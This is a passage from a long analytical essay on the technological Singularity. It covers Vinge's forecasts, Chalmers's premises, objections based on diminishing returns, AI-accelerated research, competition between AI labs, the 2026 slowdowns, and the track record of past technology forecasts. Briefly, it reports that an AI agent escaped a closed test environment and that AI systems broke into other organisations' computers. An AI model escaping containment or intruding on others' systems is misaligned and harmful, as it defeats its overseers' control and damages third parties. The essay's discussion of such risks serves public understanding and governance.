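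Vinge suggested two such obstacles. One was that single neurons might be far more powerful than most people believed, so the computers of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. The other was software. In comments from 2003, printed in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he called this the strongest argument against the Singularity, since people might build hardware as powerful as a brain and never learn to organise it. He proposed a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under that law, increasing hardware power from a million units to a billion would make software only 50% better.

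In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), Vinge also described what failure would look like. In his scenario, ever larger software projects collapse, nobody can make use of faster chips, and manufacturers stop improving them. By 2040, elderly nerds are wandering around old people's homes asking where the Singularity is. So far, almost the opposite has happened. AI companies buy all the computing power they can get, and they avoided much of the software problem by training neural networks instead of writing the programs by hand. Vinge had named the use of biological models in massively parallel machines as one of the two trends to watch.

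### The window from 2005 to 2030

In 1993 Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, so that his own forecast would not keep moving into the future. He still thought this range reasonable in 2003 and repeated it in 2010.

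Vinge's thirty years ran out in 2023, but his window has four years left. He set a high standard in his 2007 talk, defining the Singularity by the creation of beings that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension". AI that proves the Riemann hypothesis is superhuman in one important dimension, but today's systems do not meet the full standard.

Vinge didn't attach a probability to his forecast. Suppose he meant a 5% chance of a date before 2005, a 5% chance of one after 2030, and the other 90% spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 through 2030. By the end of 2026, 22 of those years will have passed, leaving about 14% for the last four years and 5% for everything after them. Someone who accepted these odds and knew only that the event had not happened by then should give it a 73% chance of happening by the end of 2030.

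But the 5% for "after 2030" also has to cover "never". If that share is 30% instead, the window starts with 65%, of which 10 percentage points are left, and the chance of an arrival by 2030 falls to 10 out of the remaining 40, or 25%. After the same 22 uneventful years, someone could be nearly confident or seriously doubtful, depending on how likely they thought the Singularity was at the start.

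The state of AI is better evidence than either calculation, and it favours Vinge. A date a few years after 2030 would have surprised him, but it would still be a good result for a forecast made in 1993. It also would not weaken his argument, because none of Good's four steps depends on the year.

### Chalmers's three premises

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, rewrote the argument so that critics could say exactly where they thought it failed. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that:

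1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so the argument doesn't yield a date. He thought human-level AI would be surprising before about 2040 but more likely than not by 2100. He considered software the main bottleneck and wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. This was a sensible reason to distrust extrapolations from hardware, but Vinge's window, which was largely based on one, now looks better than Chalmers's estimate.

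Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. A critic could reply that the brain relies on something no machine could reproduce, or that evolution was extraordinarily lucky. Chalmers thinks neither is likely but does not consider the matter completely settled.

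The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction reliably creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because a more exact copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Chalmers argues that machine learning probably is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

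Both premises look stronger now than in 2010. Developers did use machine learning, and by extending the same general method they went from systems that struggled with school mathematics to systems that settle questions the best mathematicians could not. A critic could still say that AI will not reach the average person's level in everything, especially physical work and learning on the job. The objection Chalmers imagined, that human ability happens to lie at the limit of what people can build, is much harder to defend.

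The third premise is Good's fourth step. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than they are. If the thesis holds, each machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and the 49th generation is over 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain levels off at about 21.4%.

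Faster computers could shorten the time between generations too. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers. Once the designers are programs running on those computers, the next doubling takes two years, the one after it one year, then six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop this growth, though perhaps only far above human level. Yudkowsky predicted the Singularity for 2021 but later abandoned that estimate.

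### What "absent defeaters" leaves open

A defeater, in Chalmers's definition, is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. He names several:

- **Disasters.** A nuclear war or an accident with self-replicating machines could halt technological progress, and AI systems might cause such a disaster themselves.
- **Lack of resources.** Most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of energy or something else they need.
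- **Disinclination.** People may decide that they do not want AI+, or AI+ systems may see no benefit in creating their successors.
- **Active prevention.** Governments might block the research by legal, financial or military means.

Chalmers thinks the last two are the most likely. He doesn't count everything that could prevent a Singularity as a defeater, since that would make his conclusion trivial. If intelligence has a natural ceiling, or if gains shrink quickly from one generation to the next, one of his premises is false.

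With the proviso, the argument concludes only that superintelligence will come if nothing stops people and machines from using their abilities. The probability that it will ever come is the chance that the premises are true multiplied by the chance that no lasting defeater occurs. Someone who is 90% sure of each of the three premises, given the ones before it, is 0.9³, or 73%, sure of all three. If that person also sees an 80% chance of avoiding lasting defeaters, the result is 58%. To say "when, not if", they would have to be 100% sure of each premise and of avoiding lasting defeaters.

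The defeater has to be lasting because a temporary one changes only the date. A war that set technology back by a century would push the Singularity past Vinge's window without affecting whether it ever happens. Extinction or a ban that never failed would rule it out, but Chalmers doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely. He also considers the reply that a single AI+ with a strong desire to build its successors would make the outcome inevitable. He says this may be right if that system comes first, but if others precede it, they may be able to restrain it.

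Vinge's 1993 paper has no such proviso. He admitted that the Singularity might prove impossible, but insisted that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", mainly because of competition (see "The argument that competition makes it unstoppable"). His 1983 essay did make an exception for fiction, saying that an author needed a nuclear war in between to write about an intelligible world more than a century ahead.

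### Do diminishing returns stop the loop?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but disputes the growth that supposedly follows. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and that Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with only one example. Chalmers wrote that a fairly small gap in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

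Thorstad answers that the example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that intelligence is not the same as design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but couldn't design a computer. These criticisms are fair, because one case from the 1930s and 1940s doesn't show what the 49th generation of machines will be able to do.

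Thorstad's main positive argument is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. He says that employing AI researchers would not help much, because the difficulty comes from the ideas that remain and not from the researchers.

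Replacing people with machines does change one thing, which is how fast the number of researchers can grow. The earlier equation for knowledge W and research effort N was

dW/dt = c·N·W^p,

where a p below 1 means that ideas get harder to find. The figures for computer chips gave a p of about 0.8. What happens next depends on N:

| Research effort N | Growth of W when p = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| stays fixed | eventually like the fifth power of time, with each doubling slower than the last |
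| grows by 7% a year | settles at about 35% a year |
| rises in proportion to W | reaches infinity at a finite date |

In the last row, better technology directly supplies more or better researchers, so the exponent on W becomes 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. Growth is then hyperbolic even though every idea is harder to find than the one before. Even if research effort grows more slowly than W, growth with p at 0.8 is faster than exponential as long as each doubling of W adds more than 15% to research effort. The requirement is higher if ideas in AI are much harder to find than ideas in chip design. With p at 0, each doubling of W would have to more than double research effort. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth, including Roodman's, already allow for diminishing returns. The objection therefore doesn't refute the intelligence explosion, but it does show that Good was wrong to say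 "unquestionably".

Bottlenecks are a more serious problem because they could keep N from rising with W. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process a hundred times faster but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only about nine times faster, and further improvements to the nine-tenths cannot make it more than ten times faster. AI systems can write code quickly, but better hardware also needs mines, factories and power stations, which take years to build. Once the slow part takes up most of the time, extra AI researchers add little, and growth falls back towards the case in the first row of the table.

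A tenfold acceleration would still be enormous, fitting ten years of AI research into one. This matters because Thorstad is attacking a stronger claim than the one Chalmers makes. Thorstad says that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for most versions of an intelligence explosion. He contrasts this with a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. But Chalmers asked only for superintelligence within decades of AI+, and a thousandfold increase in twenty years would easily meet that standard.

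### What does "twice as intelligent" mean?

Figures like these rest on the assumption that intelligence can be measured in units. Thorstad mostly doesn't challenge this assumption, but he points out what it implies. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion, computers became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and it is hard to say what that would mean. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear progress in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. This is close to Vinge's half-joking law about software.

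The weakness of the comparison is that whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. In chess ratings, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in a player's rating means exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent. Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and the evaluator METR has since published one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the length of software tasks AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person, had doubled about every seven months for six years.

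Chalmers concedes that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for another, such as the logarithm of the first. He therefore offers a version that doesn't refer to intelligence. It requires only some ability that helps a system create successors with more of the same ability, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. Programming is the obvious candidate. This version removes much of the vagueness, but it also weakens the conclusion. Programming skill might grow explosively, and mathematical skill with it, while skill at running a hospital or negotiating a peace treaty improves much more slowly. Chalmers regards the strength of these links as an open question.

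### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The loop is no longer purely hypothetical, because AI companies use their own systems to build the next ones. The measured gains in 2025 were small, and one trial found a slowdown. In that trial, which METR published in July 2025 as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 programmers worked through 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a random selection. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the programmers' mistake is a good reason to be wary of AI developers' own impressions of how much AI helps them.

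Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) described a more direct case of AI improving AI. AlphaEvolve, a system built on Google's Gemini models, found a way to make one operation used in training Gemini 23% faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, because that operation accounted for a small part of the work.

A later estimate is much higher. The late-2026 essay *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports METR's guess that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. AI's share is hard to isolate because more computing power, better data and new ideas from human researchers also speed up progress.

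Even if AI caused all of a company's acceleration, a short period of faster progress could come from a single jump rather than a loop. Suppose AI tools made every researcher three times as productive and then stopped improving. Research would go faster for a while, and then diminishing returns would slow it again. In an intelligence explosion, several models in a row would each have to shorten the work on the next by more than the added computing power and staff could explain.

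### Likely but not guaranteed

Bostrom's claim that a radical transformation is likely but not guaranteed is weaker than Vinge's 1993 claim and easier to defend. One of Bostrom's two conditions, that superintelligence is feasible, seems much more likely to hold now than when he set it out in 2009. The other, that current trends continue, could fail because of diminishing returns, bottlenecks or Chalmers's defeaters.

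According to Thorstad, Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats the speed at which intelligence grows as the design effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. Bostrom thought the effort would probably rise and the difficulty stay low for long enough to produce an explosion. Thorstad objects that Bostrom's examples, such as training a system on a much larger library, support only some quick early gains. Larger training runs have since helped AI reach research mathematics, which is more than a quick early gain but still far from a machine as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

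Vinge ended up closer to Bostrom than to his own earlier essays. He told *Wired* in 1995, in remarks archived by Elon University, that his claim was "very narrow": if people ever make machines as smart as humans, even smarter ones will soon follow. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he said that the Singularity was "not at all a sure thing" but was the most likely non-catastrophic scenario. He used almost the same words in 2007 and 2010. This is a weaker claim than it seems, because a person who gave catastrophe 40%, the Singularity 35% and all other futures 25% could agree with Vinge and still think that the Singularity would probably never happen.

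## The argument that competition makes it unstoppable

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles to an intelligence explosion were people deciding they did not want one and governments forbidding it. Vinge had already given a reason to doubt that either would work. If one company or country holds back, a rival will go ahead to gain the advantage. On this view, the Singularity will come even if most people don't want it, because only one group has to build it. The argument is about incentives, so it doesn't depend on any growth curve.

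### The Mechanize essay

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, have published one of the boldest versions. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay its arrival at the valley floor. This is a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course whatever people choose. Their case has four steps:

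1. Every invention depends on earlier ones, so technologies can appear only in a certain order. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses.
2. Once the earlier pieces exist, someone soon makes the invention.
3. When a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else can match, attempts to prevent it fail.
4. AI that replaces workers is such a technology. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a factory can turn out a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

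They conclude that companies will automate virtually every job, and that the only choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it. Full automation differs from the Singularity, but it would include AI research, so machines would then be designing better machines, as Good described.

Their main evidence that inventions follow quickly is that several people often make the same one independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such cases were the rule in science, and that discoveries made only once needed a special explanation.

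These cases show that no single inventor is indispensable, but nobody was trying to stop Hall, Whittle or Bell, so they don't show that an invention will appear when many people are trying to prevent it. They also include only inventions that arrived promptly. *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the governance researcher Matthijs Maas, mentions the flying shuttle, a device that speeds up weaving. It appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for five thousand years. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

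Barnett and colleagues also point out that the Aztecs, who had no contact with Europe, developed irrigation, street grids and the number zero, as the Spanish had. This is decent evidence that societies converge on broad solutions, but much weaker evidence about timing, since the Aztecs put wheels on small figurines and never built carts.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a milder case in *What Technology Wants* (2010) and *The Inevitable* (2016). He also relied on simultaneous inventions, but thought that only the general form of a technology was inevitable, so telephones had to come but the iPhone did not. Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of DeepMind, offered another version in *The Coming Wave* (2023). Fisher and Severini find his explanation unclear. At times he treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself, and at others he attributes it to demand,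 falling costs and the incentives of inventors and executives. An explanation based on incentives is easier to test, but it gives less support to a claim of certainty because incentives can change.

### Technologies that people held back

Barnett and colleagues accept that people have restrained some technologies, but argue that nuclear power had good substitutes, such as coal and gas, and that cloning people would take decades to give anyone an advantage. A fair test of their argument therefore needs cases in which the temptation was strong. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of concerns about harm that would mostly fall on others. Maas has a longer list of about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, though he says many still need analysis.

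The table compares five well-known cases with the most advanced AI.

| Technology | Stopped or slowed? | Cost and secrecy | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Stopped so far, for about a generation | Fairly cheap, easy to hide | Slow, over decades |
| Supersonic airliners | Stopped in 2003, revival under way | Expensive, impossible to hide | Modest |
| Nuclear power | Slowed, with bans in some countries | Expensive, hard to hide | Large, but substitutes exist |
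| Cooling the planet with aerosols | Use stopped so far, research only slowed | Cheap for a state, hard to hide | Huge, but shared by everyone |
| Nuclear weapons | Slowed, but nine states have them | Expensive, partly concealable | Immediate military advantage |
| Advanced AI | Slowed slightly in 2026 | Expensive, with visible data centres but hidden uses | Fast, large and easy to profit from |

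Human cloning is the clearest case of people stopping a technology. Grace notes that countries barely pursue cloning or the genetic modification of people, even without an agreement between them, although she thinks it would make them more competitive. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. This restraint is more impressive because a small laboratory could hide such work more easily than a company could hide a giant data centre. But Barnett and colleagues are right that cloning pays off slowly, so it is weak evidence about a technology that can earn billions within a year.

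In the 1960s, Britain and France together raced the Soviet Union and the United States to build a supersonic airliner. The US Congress stopped funding the American one in 1971, the US government banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, and Concorde carried its last passengers in 2003. In 2025 President Trump ordered the repeal of the ban, and the company Boom is developing a new supersonic airliner. The payoff was too small to keep the rivalry going, and AI companies don't have that problem.

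Korzekwa (2023) reports in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that safety regulation made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Until around 1970, each doubling of capacity had cut costs by a constant fraction. After that, companies built fewer plants, learned less and did not get the usual savings, so restricting the technology's use also slowed its development. Korzekwa is unsure whether restricting use would slow AI in the same way, because companies may be able to develop dangerous systems without selling them widely. A limit on AI would also be harder to enforce, because inspectors can easily recognise a nuclear plant under construction, but a data centre that trains a new model may look just like one that updates a search engine.

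His most striking case is cooling the planet by spraying aerosols into the upper atmosphere. He estimates this could cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion, yet no state has done it. A taboo among scientists also held back research, but this kind of restraint can evidently end very quickly. After the influential climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on the idea in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within about two years.

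Korzekwa's biggest doubt about these cases is whether anyone could have captured the benefits. A cooler planet helps everyone, including countries that paid nothing. He thinks the actual incentive may have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion, and expects AI developers to keep more of the value they create. Maas adds that restraint was often easier when a project had a long, uncertain path with nothing to sell along the way, or when a single institution controlled it, but neither condition holds for AI.

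Nuclear weapons are the closest match in the size of the advantage they offer, and Barnett and colleagues treat them as the real test of whether people can control technology. Maas reports that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. Even an enormous military advantage therefore does not force every state to build. But some states did build the bomb, and the argument that the Singularity is inevitable requires only one builder.

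The more companies that could build the technology, the less likely it is that all of them will hold back. Suppose each of 20 companies has a 90% chance of holding back and they decide independently. The chance that all of them hold back is 0.9^20, or 12%. With five companies it is 59%. A law or a shared fear that affected all the companies at once could make it much more likely that they all hold back.

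How long a ban lasts also depends on whether its risk of collapse changes over time. If a ban has a constant 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century and will almost certainly fail eventually. Barnett and colleagues would then be right that people can only delay a technology. But the risk could also fall as a ban becomes normal. If the chance of collapse is 10% in the first decade and halves in each decade after that, the ban has an 81% chance of lasting for ever. The historical cases are too recent to tell which pattern is more realistic.

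### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose two companies can either race or slow down. A company gets 10 points for leading, 5 for keeping level and 0 for falling behind. Each company that races also raises the risk of a disaster, which lowers both companies' expected scores by d points. The table shows one company's score.

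| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 5 | −d |
| Company races | 10 − d | 5 − 2d |

Racing instead of slowing down changes the company's score by 5 − d in either column. If d is below 5, racing raises the company's score whatever the rival does, even though both would be better off if both slowed down. If d is above 5, racing lowers the score, and the dilemma disappears. The outcome therefore depends on how dangerous the companies think AI is. Grace (2023) similarly argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the AI itself may win an AI race.

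However, the companies may disagree about the danger. If four of them put d at 8 and a fifth puts it at 2, the fifth will race alone. This is the strongest part of the argument from competition, because convincing most developers of the danger is not enough to stop them all.

The game also assumes that a rival keeps its speed when the leader slows down, which may be wrong for China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American ones. Chinese companies save effort by training on the outputs of American models and copying methods that already work. If American companies held new models back for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from them, and the gap might not shrink much. This makes a short American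 slowdown less risky than it seems, but it doesn't show that a lead of several months would last through a pause of several years.

### How belief in inevitability can make it come true

Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believe it is. Anyone who is sure a rival will build it has a strong reason to try to build it first.

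In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the user RogerDearnaley gives the example of a cautious company that thinks AI has about an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it, but only 60% if a rival does. Such a company would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely.

The calculation changes if others might stop too. Suppose the chance of a good outcome would be 95% if everyone slowed down. The company should then stop if it thinks there is more than a 57% chance that the others would follow, since 0.57 × 95 + 0.43 × 60 is about 80. A company that is certain someone will build AI anyway puts that chance at zero, so it keeps going. If every company reasons this way, they all keep going, as each expected the others to.

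Maas gives a historical example of a belief holding a technology back. People in England left mechanised sawmills undeveloped for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had outlawed them. For AI, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who sees a feeling of inevitability and helplessness among people who build AI. She says some of them want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

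Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, accuses the Mechanize essay of encouraging this attitude by telling readers that they can't stop the automators and might as well join them. He thinks people can still choose which technologies to develop first. The essay does end by inviting readers to apply for a job and "help accelerate the inevitable", which would be odd advice if individual effort made no difference. One possible reply is that effort changes the date but not the outcome.

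A self-fulfilling prophecy still comes true, so this effect does not refute the inevitability claim. But it conflicts with the Mechanize founders' statement that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now," because if belief helps cause the outcome, changing that belief could change the outcome. Nobody has measured how large the effect is, and the potential profits from AI would attract developers even if none of them thought it was inevitable.

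### The slowdowns of late 2026

AI companies began to slow parts of their work in 2026, partly because their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. The company said it did this "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that his company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve its security and alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions.

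Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic has delayed only one stage of one model's development, while the rest of its research continues.

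Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. The table combines its results with Lifland's.

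| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months* | about 3.5 to 5 months* | 126 days |

*Lifland's estimates are for a wait of 60 to 90 days.

These figures assume that the rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Even so, the delays are modest, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that there are six more generations of models between the start of self-improvement and a critical level of capability. If all research stopped during each of the six 14-day waits, the total delay would be 84 days, whereas the modelled delay is 37 days.

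Outsiders also have little way to check what Anthropic has done. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. But the delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share offering documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay did not frighten investors. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

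Also on 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes them as wanting shared standards to avoid putting cautious companies "at a competitive disadvantage". Shared limits are the right kind of remedy for a prisoner's dilemma because they would apply to everyone at once. But Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, the proposal gives a company that still wants to race no reason to stop.

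### Unstopped or unstoppable?

Companies had not stopped advanced AI as of 2026, but that is poor evidence that nobody can, because none of the year's measures was meant to stop it. In remarks printed in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman wrote in September that "pacing" did not mean "stopping". A six-week delay that sets progress back by three days does not show that a halt would fail, just as a small tax that barely reduces smoking does not show that a ban would fail.

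Amodei goes further, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. He says that authoritarian states must not build it first, but also that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So he thinks his own company can stop but doubts that everyone else would.

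Lifland thinks governments should try to find out whether AI development can be slowed. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown with China, resuming only if the talks fail. He believes making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. If a serious attempt at such a slowdown failed, that would be good evidence for the argument from competition. No one has made such an attempt yet, and the argument rests on the example of nuclear weapons, the size of the payoff and the companies' low expectations of one another.

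OpenAI's position has shifted. The company said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it was neither possible nor desirable for society to stop AGI for ever. Altman and Brockman now say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. The two statements are about different levels of AI, and the new one has required little of the company so far, but in it Altman and Brockman treat never building superintelligence as a real option.

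Like any of Chalmers's defeaters, an agreement on restraint would rule out the Singularity only if it lasted. Competition makes it likely, but not certain, that such an agreement would eventually fail.

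## How often long-range technology forecasts come true

Kurzweil, Vinge and the founders of Mechanize argue in different ways, but all forecast technology decades ahead. Others have made such forecasts since at least the 1960s, often with great confidence, and many of the dates they predicted have now passed.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which became one of the most respected works of professional futurism. It drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation Kahn had helped to found. The book lists 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century, including business computers and human hibernation.

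Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities judge 100 technology forecasts and found that about 45 had come true on time. The experts used a five-point scale, which Muehlhauser (2016) describes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 ("Okay") a good one that had come true, and a 3 ("Not Yet") one that might still happen. The last two grades, "Oops" and "What?", were for predictions that were wrong or absurd. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

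This cut-off was stricter than it looks, because an item could fail even when seven of the eight judges thought it had come true. If seven gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the item failed. Vague wording, however, made some forecasts easier to fulfil. It seems almost certain that "new techniques for keeping physically fit" would appear within 33 years, and the judges disagreed most about items like this one.

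The judges gave the highest marks to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses of lasers. They gave the lowest to forecasts of hibernation for days or years, digging and mining with nuclear explosives, and inexpensive defence against ballistic missiles. Albright sorted the list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications were correct, while no other field did better than about 50%.

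Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than this. They wrote that one could find "a responsible opinion" that each item was very likely before 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the items to come true. He cites the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Those odds correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have put the items on the main list above 83%.

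They also wrote that the book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future, which makes this reading less certain. But Muehlhauser's arithmetic is hard to dismiss. Two well-informed people with a staff of analysts seem to have been about 90% sure of predictions that came true less than half the time.

### Why one study found 14% and another 76%

A larger study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), collected forecasts from many authors and tested whether nine characteristics of the forecasts affected their accuracy. Only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a significant effect. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the study's hit rates as 38 to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones.

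Fye's team counted a forecast as successful if the event happened early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A ten-year forecast could therefore be off by three years, and a thirty-year forecast by nine. By this rule, Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of human-level AI by 2029 will count as successful if human-level AI arrives between 2020 and 2038. Long forecasts did much worse than short ones, even though the rule allowed them larger errors.

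A follow-up for the US defence department used more data. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Short-range forecasts again did best, and six of the eight forecasting methods beat a random guess. Nobody knows how often a random guess about technology would come true, which limits what this comparison can show. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, was not convinced by the random guesses Fye's team used.

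Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, found that forecasts were far more accurate, over an even longer period. They collected 81 predictions of what ground warfare would be like in 2020 from five sources, most of them from the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored each prediction from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76, although the scientists scored the predictions about two years before 2020.

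| | Fye and colleagues | Kott and Perconti |
|---|---|---|
| Years ahead | up to about 20 | 20 to 30 |
| What had to happen | the predicted event | a system tested, on sale or in experimental use, in any advanced country |
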